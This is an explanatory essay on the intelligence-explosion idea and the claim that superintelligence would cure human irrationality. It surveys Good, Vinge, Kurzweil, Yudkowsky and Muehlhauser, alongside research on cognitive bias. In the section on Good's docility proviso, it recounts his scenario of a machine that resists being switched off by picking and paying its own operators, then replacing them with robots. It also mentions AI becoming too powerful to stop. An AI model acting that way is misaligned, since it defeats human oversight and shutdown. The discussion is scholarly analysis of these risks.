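# The intelligence explosion and the claim that it would cure human irrationality

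## What an intelligence explosion is, and how intelligence differs from rationality

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, so that machine intelligence rises very fast and far exceeds human intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea and gave it its best-known form in 1965. Writers have since argued over whether it could happen, how soon, and whether people would survive it. Some have also claimed that the resulting superhuman intellect would rid humanity of its errors of reasoning. Judging this claim requires knowing what Good argued and distinguishing intelligence from rationality, because the claim assumes that enough intelligence will produce rationality.

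### Good's argument

Good (1916–2009) was a statistician and codebreaker. In 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War, where he worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers. After the war he worked on early computers at Manchester University. He later taught statistics at Virginia Tech and advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Most of the paper concerns the brain, and how groups of nerve cells, or a machine that imitates them, might store and recall meanings. The passage that made it famous is only three sentences long. Its steps are these:

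1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

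The definition in step 1 is very demanding. A program that beat everyone at chess and mathematics but could not plan a military campaign or write a decent novel would not meet it. The explosion itself requires much less, because steps 2 to 4 depend only on the ability to design machines. An explosion might therefore begin with systems that were outstanding at AI research and mediocre at other things.

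Step 3 also has a gap, because steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine designs better than people do, not that it can design something better than itself. The missing premise is probably that the first ultraintelligent machine was the best that human designers could manage, so a better designer should manage something better. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to design. A writer at Gizmodo called Good's passage "a simple and elegant proof", which is too generous. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from the same passage and treats it as an open problem about growth rates, namely the return from using intelligence to produce more intelligence.

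Good (1962) had described the process more concretely a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could match a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how its own parts fitted together and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At this stage he expected an explosive development in science, and by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He expected medicine, for example, to make giant strides every month.

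Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In the 1965 paper he said, a little more cautiously, that it was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century. Both dates have passed, which counts against Good as a forecaster but less against his argument, which concerns what would follow once somebody had built such a machine. He allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that people might have to settle for machines "merely fantastically useful" at retrieving information and translating languages, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

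Good also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Writers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both arrangements and, more loosely, for any feedback loop in which AI helps to build more capable AI, with or without human help. A laboratory whose engineers use this year's model to write the code for next year's model is running such a loop, though people remain part of it and may set its pace. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would eventually design all later machines without people, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

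### The docility condition

The proviso at the end of the argument is often left out. On Organism.earth's page of quotations from Good, the sentence ends at "ever make", and Good himself dropped the proviso when he restated his forecast later in the paper. Leaving it out changes the meaning considerably, because it removes the condition that the machine must help people stay in control before they can stop inventing.

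The proviso is also circular. People are supposed to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they would have good reason to trust its answer only if it were already under control.

Good returned to this worry over several decades. Luke Muehlhauser collected many of the relevant passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI. In 1959, Good wrote that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he responded to the suggestion that people could always switch off the power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators and good pay for them. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and replace them with robots later. According to his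 assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he wrote in an unpublished 1998 statement that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction, which suggests he had come to doubt the first sentence of his 1965 paper.

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway process but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He thought a machine of the kind Good described would not be a tool of humankind, any more than humans are tools of rabbits.

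### Turing and von Neumann

Turing had a similar idea before Good. In 1951 he described ways machines might learn, and concluded that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He expected machines to take control at some stage. However, the passage Muehlhauser quotes does not mention machines designing their successors.

The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to that mechanism in his 1949 lectures on automata, or machines that follow rules, and particularly on automata that build other automata. Ordinarily the product is simpler than the producer, as when a large factory makes bicycles. Von Neumann held that this is true only below a critical level of complexity. Above it, an automaton could produce others more complex than itself, which could do the same, and the process could "become explosive". But he was writing about complexity,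 and a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent. Good added the idea that the product would be a better designer, so each machine would be better able to design the next.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many people now call the intelligence explosion the "singularity", a word that appears in a memoir of von Neumann published after his death by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam did not mention thinking machines in that sentence or make clear which of the two men supplied the word.

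In mathematics, a singularity can be a finite time at which a quantity becomes infinite. A quantity that doubles every year never reaches such a point, because it is finite at every date. But if the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Writers on technology seldom mean the word this literally, and they use it for at least three different ideas.

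One is *accelerating technology*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated existing trends to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to have meant something similar in July 2026, when he said that "we are now in the singularity" and called it part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point.

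Vinge emphasized unpredictability: his Singularity is the point at which people must discard their models of the world because minds greater than theirs are driving events. He had encountered this problem as a novelist, and reported that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now reached the unknowable in the near future. He considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity and named several possible sources for it besides a computer that wakes up: large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intellect arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

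The remaining idea is Good's *feedback loop*. Any of the three could occur without the others. Human engineers could keep technology accelerating for decades with no machine designing its successor. A single superhuman mind that never improved itself could still make the future impossible to forecast. And a feedback loop might run slowly enough for people to follow what was happening. Many authors nevertheless treat the three ideas as the same. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that later authors have called Good's intelligence explosion the "technological singularity", citing Kurzweil and Vinge together. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the definitions conflict. If Kurzweil is right that today's trends can be extended past the arrival of superhuman AI, then the future is less abrupt than Good expected and more predictable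 than Vinge expected.

The meaning chosen affects how well one can support the promise that people will become more rational. Anyone who agrees with Vinge that people cannot foresee life beyond the singularity has little basis for making that promise. Good's feedback loop is a better basis because it at least proposes a mechanism, and one can ask what that mechanism would produce.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

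The product of an intelligence explosion is usually called superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book of that title, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Brundage (2015), in a review of the book, defines it in much the same way. Bostrom's definition is slightly more lenient than Good's, which covers every intellectual activity. Both definitions describe what the system can do and leave open how it does it.

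A mind might exceed human performance by thinking faster. One that worked exactly like a person's, but a million times as fast, would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. He thought it could still be dangerous, because a prisoner with years to think for every few minutes of the guards' time would probably find a way out. But he thought strong superhumanity would require more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would produce a single human insight unless someone rewired it.

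If a person who habitually misreads evidence began to think a million times as fast, they might simply reach the wrong conclusion sooner. Extra speed should help with the many mistakes that come from haste, but it is less obvious that it would help with the rest.

### Intelligence and rationality

Intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. Philosophers and psychologists divide rationality into how well a person's beliefs fit the evidence and how well their choices fit their goals.

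Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs in proportion to the evidence. Good's own habits of mind supply an example. He was a Bayesian, one of the statisticians who treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as data come in. He did not believe in God, but according to Gizmodo he gave God's existence a small positive probability, so that he would be able to learn from new data if any turned up. The rule behind this is short:

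odds after the evidence = odds before × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

Suppose somebody gives God's existence one chance in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999, and then sees something a hundred times more likely if God exists than if not. The odds become 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Somebody who starts at zero stays at zero whatever they see, because zero times anything is zero, so even a very clever person who starts there can't learn from evidence on this question.

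Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. A man who expects rain on good evidence and wants to stay dry, but leaves his umbrella at home for no reason, has a sound belief and makes a poor choice. His neighbour, who is certain of rain because of a dream and takes an umbrella, makes a good choice given an unfounded belief.

Calling any of this irrational requires a standard. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser's standard is the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory (the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty). A bias is a systematic departure from such a standard. Bathroom scales that vary by a kilo either way are unreliable, but scales that always read two kilos light are biased, and weighing oneself more often will not correct the error.

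An intelligent person can be irrational in both her choices and her beliefs. For example, an accountant has put some of her savings into a company at £20 a share, and the price has fallen to £8. She would not buy the shares at £8, and she would advise a client in her position to sell, because what the client paid has no bearing on what the shares will do next. But she keeps her own because selling would make the loss feel final. She takes the company's good quarterly results at face value and finds ingenious reasons to dismiss the bad ones. Her choice works against her goal of having more money when she retires, and her beliefs no longer fit the evidence. She is using some of her intelligence to make excuses, and a less intelligent investor might have run out of them sooner. Psychologists have studied at length how common such cases are.

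If her real aim were to avoid the pain of selling at a loss, keeping the shares might serve it fairly well. This is one reason an accusation of bias is meaningless until the accuser states the standard being used.

Some shortfalls in reasoning come from limited time, memory and computing power rather than from a bias like the accountant's. Bounded rationality means reasoning as well as those limits allow. Someone who buys the first decent kettle they find, without comparing the two hundred on sale elsewhere, may miss the best one and still be acting sensibly, because the search would take more effort than it was worth. A faster mind could compare all two hundred, but more speed would probably do little for the accountant, who has already had months to think about her shares.

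The same distinction appears in definitions of AI. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a study guide to Bostrom's book, reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook sorts these definitions into four types: thinking humanly, thinking rationally, acting humanly and acting rationally. The difference matters for the claim that an intelligence explosion would cure human irrationality, though the guide considers it probably not too important for its own purposes. A machine that thought as humans do could have human biases however fast it ran. If intelligence is instead defined as skill at acting rationally, a superintelligence is rational by definition, and the hard question is whether an intelligence explosion would produce a superintelligence in that sense.

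Even a perfectly rational machine would make no difference to the accountant until it changed her mind or made the decision for her. Good touched on this in 1962, half in jest. He wrote that machines with the right motivation could make useful political and economic suggestions, and that they would amount to an effective *deus ex machina*, provided the suggestions were sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

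## The argument that superintelligence would end human irrationality

The claim that a superintelligence would cure human irrationality has a weak, a middle and a strong version. The accountant described earlier, who keeps her losing shares because selling would make the loss feel final, illustrates the difference. The weak version is that machines will reason better than people, so a machine in her position would sell. The middle version is that people will decide better with the help of machines, so she would sell too, either because a machine advised her to or because she let it manage her savings. The strong version is that people will stop being irrational, so neither she nor anyone else would be inclined to cling to bad investments.

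Support for one of these claims is not support for the next. Pocket calculators have done arithmetic better than people for half a century, and people who use them get more sums right. Yet most of these users still can't multiply 17 by 24 in their heads, and some have probably got worse at mental arithmetic.

### Machines that reason better than people

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel prize for his work on judgement and choice, supports the weak claim. His *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019) responds to a paper that the economist Colin Camerer gave at a conference in September 2017. Kahneman ended with a story, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch* reproduces. A well-known novelist who was planning a book about a love triangle between two humans and a robot had asked him how the robot would differ from the people. Kahneman proposed that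 it would be much better at statistical reasoning, less fond of stories, more emotionally intelligent and wiser.

Kahneman used "wisdom" to mean "broad framing", or looking at many choices together instead of one at a time. Suppose a shop offers a £30 warranty on each of twenty appliances, and each appliance has a 5% chance of needing a £200 repair. A customer who considers only the toaster may well buy the warranty, because £30 seems small beside a £200 bill. But all twenty warranties would cost £600, while the repairs would cost about £200 on average, so a customer who can afford an occasional bill should decline all the warranties.

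Kahneman made this prediction while advising a novelist, and it has more authority about people than about robots. It doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since an ordinary spreadsheet can add up twenty warranties. In his prediction, the two humans in the love triangle still think as narrowly as they did before the robot arrived.

Camerer (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, suggests a more specific reason why a machine might do better. On one view, human judgement resembles a machine-learning program that overfits, meaning that it treats chance patterns in its data as general rules. A manager who has hired two excellent people, both rowers, may begin to favour rowers. Engineers can reduce overfitting with regularization, which penalizes complicated rules that the data barely support. Camerer argues that people do not naturally apply such a penalty to their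 own judgements.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan proposed a much deeper human limitation in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), arguing that the human mind is inherently committed to a division between subject and object, roughly the conviction that there is a self in here and a world out there. He suggested that an AI without our biological heritage might overcome it. Shanahan drew on Wittgenstein and on Buddhist thinkers such as Nagarjuna and Dogen. In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, he later described the paper as playful and speculative.

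It is debatable whether this limitation counts as irrationality. A person can believe in a self and still obey every law of logic, probability theory and decision theory, so the belief isn't a bias in the usual sense. It would be an error only if the division were false, and philosophers disagree about that. The paper also raises a difficulty for anyone hoping for an intelligence explosion, which is that a better mind might not want to build a still better one. The website Organism.earth summarizes Shanahan as suggesting that a mind free of the obsession with self might reach a Zen-like peace and bring the singularity to a halt.

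### Better decisions with the help of machines

Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early is a version of the middle claim, since it implies that people will not manage on their own. Vinge gave more thought to how machines would help. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for computers and networks that extend human minds, and expected it to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than building an AI from nothing. In 1993, he thought somebody with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, and he wanted people to guide their decision-support programs instead of consulting them as oracles.

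One of his proposals does address a familiar failure of reasoning. He imagined meeting software that would keep each member's expertise separate from "ego issues" so that the group could concentrate on its task. The idea is appealing because committees sometimes defer to a senior colleague who is plainly wrong.

But Vinge worried that amplifying human intelligence would leave people's motives unchanged. He wrote that it would create "a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have made people see competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign. This is a problem for the hope of a cure, because amplification, which he considered the easier route to superhuman intelligence, starts with irrational human minds.

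In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2025) makes a cautious version of the middle claim. He considers what would happen if AI drove a century of technological progress in a few years. People would face one consequential, hard-to-reverse decision after another, on matters such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and the moral standing of digital beings. MacAskill includes better collective decision-making among the opportunities of such a period, but he also argues that people cannot always delegate the challenges to future AI systems. One likely reason is that some decisions may come up before any AI is good enough, or trustworthy enough, to help with them. People might therefore need better judgement before an intelligence explosion could help them acquire it.

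### People who are no longer irrational

Vinge also asked what people should want if they could have their most extravagant hopes. He answered that humans would become their own successors. Others might choose to stay as they were, and he thought that treating them kindly might include letting them appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. They would be wrong about who was in charge, though perhaps reasonably so, given what they could see.

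Vinge was unsure that much of the original person would survive, even in those who changed. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow feeling it could have with its earlier self. In the abstract of the 1993 paper, he had forecast that the human era would end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. If so, the accountant who owned the shares might be replaced by a different being rather than cured of irrationality.

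Kurzweil is more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that people would transcend the limits of their biological bodies and brains, partly by using tiny robots to augment the brain from inside. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. In 2010 Kurzweil estimated that 86% of his predictions had been accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower.

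It is unclear what a billionfold increase in intelligence would mean for rationality, because Kurzweil's arguments mostly concern computing power, and nobody measures sound judgement in units that can be multiplied like that. He also expected future machines to be human-like and to reflect human values, which he saw as part of the defence against dangerous AI. But machines that closely resembled people might also share their biases. More broadly, Sarosiek (2025) argues in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* that Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, neglects the ethical and social dilemmas of such profound changes, and that technology alone cannot solve humanity's most pressing problems.

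In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce describes humans who rewrite their own genes with the help of "narrow" AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks, in a feedback loop of mutual enhancement. On this account, people themselves improve, so nobody needs to pass the benefits from machines to them. The process would probably be slow, since each pass would take about twenty-five years if it had to wait for genetically altered children to grow up and become scientists. Pearce also mainly promises an end to ageing, disease and suffering.

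### Yudkowsky's early promises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now better known for warning about AI, was among the most enthusiastic of these writers when he was seventeen. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he found Vinge's idea in a library copy of *True Names* and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it to a mailing list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The essay offered an interim meaning of life, which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

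The version of the essay that people now read may not be the one Yudkowsky announced. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than one updated in 2000. Yudkowsky's mailing list posts are therefore a safer guide to what he thought in 1996.

In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that people should make transhumans, or enhanced humans, as soon as possible and that "they'll handle everything else". He claimed that transhumans would solve in seconds any problem that anyone on the list cared to discuss. He based this partly on his own experience. He had spent days on a program that kept crashing, during a period when he felt he had lost his abilities. When they returned, he removed the bugs and doubled the program's speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked his readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times.

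The anecdote is weak evidence, since most programmers go faster on a second attempt. It is also about somebody else solving problems. If transhumans handled everything, other people might be just as irrational as before but have fewer occasions to show it.

The next day Yudkowsky proposed that minds might become qualitatively smarter through a "Perceptual Transcend", in which thoughts that one generation has to assemble become basic units of thought for the next. For example, a child works out 7 × 8 by adding sevens, while an adult just sees 56. He suggested that a mind one such step beyond today's could take in all human knowledge in an instant, as people now take in a picture. He admitted that he had invented the concept in about thirty seconds.

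He also argued that the resulting minds, which he called Powers, would be ethical. The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A mind that acts on goals benefits from questioning them. If a tissue is within reach, for instance, there is no need to cross the room for one.
2. Most goals serve further goals, and the chain usually ends in something that evolution or upbringing supplied and nobody has justified.
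3. A sufficiently smart mind would question those final goals as well, and would look for a goal that justified itself.
4. If human lives have objective meaning, the Powers would therefore discover it and act accordingly.

This goes further than ordinary instrumental rationality, which takes a person's goals as given. It depends on two large assumptions: that objective values exist, and that a mind that discovered them would care about them. Yudkowsky accepted that the argument depended on the first. He wrote that if lives had no objective meaning, ethically speaking he did not mind if the Powers used people for spare atoms.

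Yudkowsky (1999) came closest to the strong claim three years later, in *Dreams of Transcendence*, where he hoped for "endless growth for every human being", including growth in mind, intelligence and strength of personality. This promise covers everyone, and includes what people would become as well as what they would receive. But it is still a promise of intelligence, and readers have to infer that people would also become more rational.

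Yudkowsky has since abandoned much of this. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him how his vision differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky replied that outcomes are not good by default and that it is false to tell people they are headed for wonderful times. He did not expect the first superhuman intelligence to come from merging humans with machines. He also left open whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion or fizzle out.

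### From human bias to utopia

Of these writers, Muehlhauser covers the most steps between human bias and a transformed world. *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is a series of his online essays, collected into a book for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Muehlhauser expected machines to surpass human intelligence this century, and thought that handling this event wisely would be the most important thing people could ever do.

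Muehlhauser began with human reasoning in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, where he told self-described sceptics that rules of thumb such as "correlation does not imply causation" were only a useful start. Cognitive scientists had spent forty years working out how human thinking goes wrong. He wrote that his understanding of rationality was the main reason he took the problems of superintelligence seriously. The series' *Bibliography* therefore lists papers on bias by Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky alongside Good's 1965 paper. It also lists research on debiasing and on whether statistical training helps people with everyday problems.

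*Engineering Utopia* presents the series' vision of the future. In it, Muehlhauser argued that a superintelligence acting on people's behalf could help them do without pain. No law of physics requires pain, which results from human biology and people's ignorance of how to change it. Pain warns people about injuries, but another system could give the warning without the hurt. He applied similar reasoning to ageing and death, and expected machines that build things atom by atom to end poverty. He also expected people to become stronger and more fulfilled over time, while still facing challenges.

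Muehlhauser did not include bias in this list, though his reasoning seems to extend to it, since no law of physics requires people to keep putting money into failing projects either. But one important difference between bias and pain is that people in pain generally know it and want it to stop, whereas the accountant thinks her excuses are good reasons. She would not ask for a cure, and giving her one anyway raises questions that giving painkillers to people who want them does not.

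The order of the series also matters, because Muehlhauser wanted people to become more rational *before* the explosion so that they could handle it well. He did not say that the explosion would make them more rational. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise expected enormous benefits only from a controlled explosion, and warned that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. If control takes good judgement, people need to become somewhat more rational before the explosion.

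The outline in LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* uses human bias for a different purpose, as evidence that minds much better than ours are possible. It cites research on bias to show that evolution did not design the human brain for building civilizations and that the brain has obvious faults. It then turns to how far and how fast an AI might improve. The argument does not address whether anyone would fix the faults in human minds.

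### The cure argument

The most ambitious parts of these promises fit together into a single argument, which one can call the cure argument:

1. Humans are irrational in ways that matter.
2. Once machines could improve machines, the improvement would be explosive.
3. The improvement would go far enough to produce a mind capable of correcting human irrationality.
4. That mind would itself be rational.
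5. Its rationality would reach people.

Therefore, an intelligence explosion would end human irrationality.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of the authors discussed here states all five premises and draws the conclusion, so an objection to the argument is not necessarily an objection to any author's own view.

The argument needs each of its premises. If human errors were trivial, like buying the second-best kettle, premise 1 would be false and there would be little to cure. "Rational" must also mean the same thing in premises 1 and 4. For example, a machine that handled probabilities perfectly would not obviously help with the division between self and world that Shanahan describes.

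Premise 2 is about how fast machine intelligence improves, while premise 3 is about how much it improves in total. If a score for machine intelligence doubled every month for six months and then stopped rising, the growth would be explosive by any normal standard, but the final score would be only 64 times the original. If correcting human irrationality took a thousandfold improvement, that would fall well short. Steady progress might reach the required level in a century. People might then become rational without an explosion, so premise 2 is necessary only for the claim that an explosion would make them rational.

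The need for premise 4 is clearest with a hypothetical machine that invents new physics and designs excellent computer chips but, like the accountant, explains away evidence that it has made a mistake. Such a machine might pass every test that matters for building its successor. It is an open question whether a mind that capable could have this fault.

Even a perfectly rational machine might not help people, because its goals might have nothing to do with them. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, report the concern that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for people to stop, which could be disastrous if its goals differed from theirs. They add that it is difficult to specify what people want. A milder version of the problem already exists in recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online. Camerer notes that these systems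 can use people's limited attention either to benefit or to harm them. A machine that understood the accountant's weakness could help her overcome it, or exploit it to sell her more bad shares.

If the machine does aim to help, it might advise the accountant, take over her investments or change how her mind works. Advice works only if she follows it. Letting the machine manage her investments should lead to better decisions, but it would not improve her reasoning. Only a change in the accountant herself, through teaching or altering her brain, would fulfil the strong claim.

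Correcting only some biases could make matters worse. In his interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky described a "Valley of Bad Rationality", in which someone corrects some of their errors but not the others that used to cancel them out. For example, a man always underestimates his journey to work by ten minutes, but his watch runs ten minutes fast, so he arrives on time. If he corrects only the watch, he will be late every day. Yudkowsky thought people should not worry too much about this, and he is probably right about ordinary self-improvement. The problem would matter more if a machine corrected a few biases in everyone at once.

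### Who holds which premise

The table below shows which premises each author supports, at least in part, and what each author says people could gain. The entry for Yudkowsky covers only his early posts.

| Author | Premises supported | What people would get |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 and 3 | Survival, and no further need to invent, if the machine is docile |
| Vinge | 2, 3 and part of 1 | At best, a chance to become their own successors |
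| Kurzweil | 3, and 5 by merging with machines | Escape from the limits of biological brains |
| Yudkowsky | 2, 3, and versions of 1, 4 and 5 | Endless growth in mind and intelligence |
| Muehlhauser | 1, 2 and 3 | An end to pain, ageing and poverty, if all goes well |
| Shanahan | Versions of 1 and 4 | No specific promise |
| Kahneman | 1 and 4 | No specific promise |
| MacAskill | 2 and part of 5 | An opportunity for better collective decisions |

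The young Yudkowsky comes closest to holding all five premises. His version of premise 1 was that ordinary humans are born with a "causal blind spot", and his version of premise 4 was that the Powers would question all their goals. But he was writing about smartness and ethics, and he did not connect either to the biases that psychologists study.

Premise 5 has the least support. Kahneman knew as much about human bias as anyone, but he predicted a wiser robot rather than wiser people. Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky promised to transform people, but they described the result as more intelligence and seem to have assumed that better judgement would come with it. A defender of the cure argument has to connect Kahneman's work to theirs, and none of the writers discussed here has argued for that connection in detail.

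Any argument with this many steps also warrants caution. Yudkowsky told Horgan about an experiment at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group of experts estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that diplomatic relations with it would break down completely. A separate group estimated the probability of the breakdown alone, and gave a lower figure. The added detail made the story sound more plausible, but the estimates can't both be right, because two events together are never more probable than either one alone.

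The cure argument has five premises. If each had an 80% probability, given that the earlier ones were true, the probability of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it would be about 59%. These numbers are only illustrations, and they measure the chance that this argument is sound. The chance that people become more rational could be higher, because gradual progress in AI or better teaching of statistics might make them so without an intelligence explosion.

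## How irrational humans are, and by what standard

The first premise of the cure argument is that humans are irrational in ways that matter. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people break the rules of probability, but they disagree about why this happens and whether it makes people irrational. The causes matter here because more intelligence would correct some kinds of error but might not correct others.

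### Judging by resemblance

Much of the evidence comes from the heuristics-and-biases programme, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s. They argued that people seldom calculate a probability and instead answer an easier question, such as how quickly examples come to mind or how closely someone resembles a stereotype. These mental shortcuts, called heuristics, often work, because common things tend to be easy to remember, but they lead to predictable errors when the easy question and the hard one have different answers.

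Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. A second group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7. But every seven-letter word ending in "ing", such as "walking", has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second number can't be smaller. People find it easier to think of words that end in "ing" than words with "n" as the sixth letter.

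The same mistake with probabilities is called the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The professional forecasters who were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland made a version of it. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Linda sounds like a feminist and does not sound like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the option resemble her more.

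One objection is that the students understood "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the first option to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of a new group still rated the combination as more probable. In another experiment they avoided the word "probable". They offered students $25 if the sequence of colours they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence comes up, the shorter one does too, but 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one, presumably because it looked more typical of a mostly green die.

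Experts in the subject made this error too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a given illness was to have them. One list, for a woman with a blood clot in the lung, included partial paralysis, which is very unusual, and partial paralysis combined with a typical symptom, shortness of breath. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked such a combination as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers showed a different group of physicians that they had made this error, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

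### A positive test result

A related error is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is in the first place. The standard example is a medical test:

- A woman of forty goes for routine breast screening. About 1% of women like her have breast cancer.
- If a woman has cancer, there is an 80% chance that the test will be positive.
- If she does not have cancer, there is still a 9.6% chance that it will be positive.
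- Her test is positive. How likely is it that she has cancer?

We can calculate the probability with the rule for updating odds given earlier. Before the test, the odds that she has cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is about 8.3 times as likely if she has cancer as if she does not (80 ÷ 9.6). The odds after the test are therefore 8.3 to 99, a probability of about 7.8%.

Most people guess far higher. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) recounts an earlier finding that 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability between 70% and 80%. They probably confused the chance of a positive test given cancer, which is 80%, with the chance of cancer given a positive test. A physician who makes this mistake will frighten a patient more than the evidence warrants, and may press her towards treatment she does not need.

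### Counting people instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage disputed that such results show people can't weigh evidence. They compared the tests to feeding binary numbers to a pocket calculator, which would produce nonsense even though it can multiply. Percentages came into wide use only in the nineteenth century. For most of human history, people learned about risks by seeing cases one at a time and remembering roughly how many had turned out each way. If human reasoning evolved to use such counts, researchers should use them when testing how well people reason.

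Stated this way, the same medical problem begins with 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer. That is 7.8% again, but the answer is now much easier to see.

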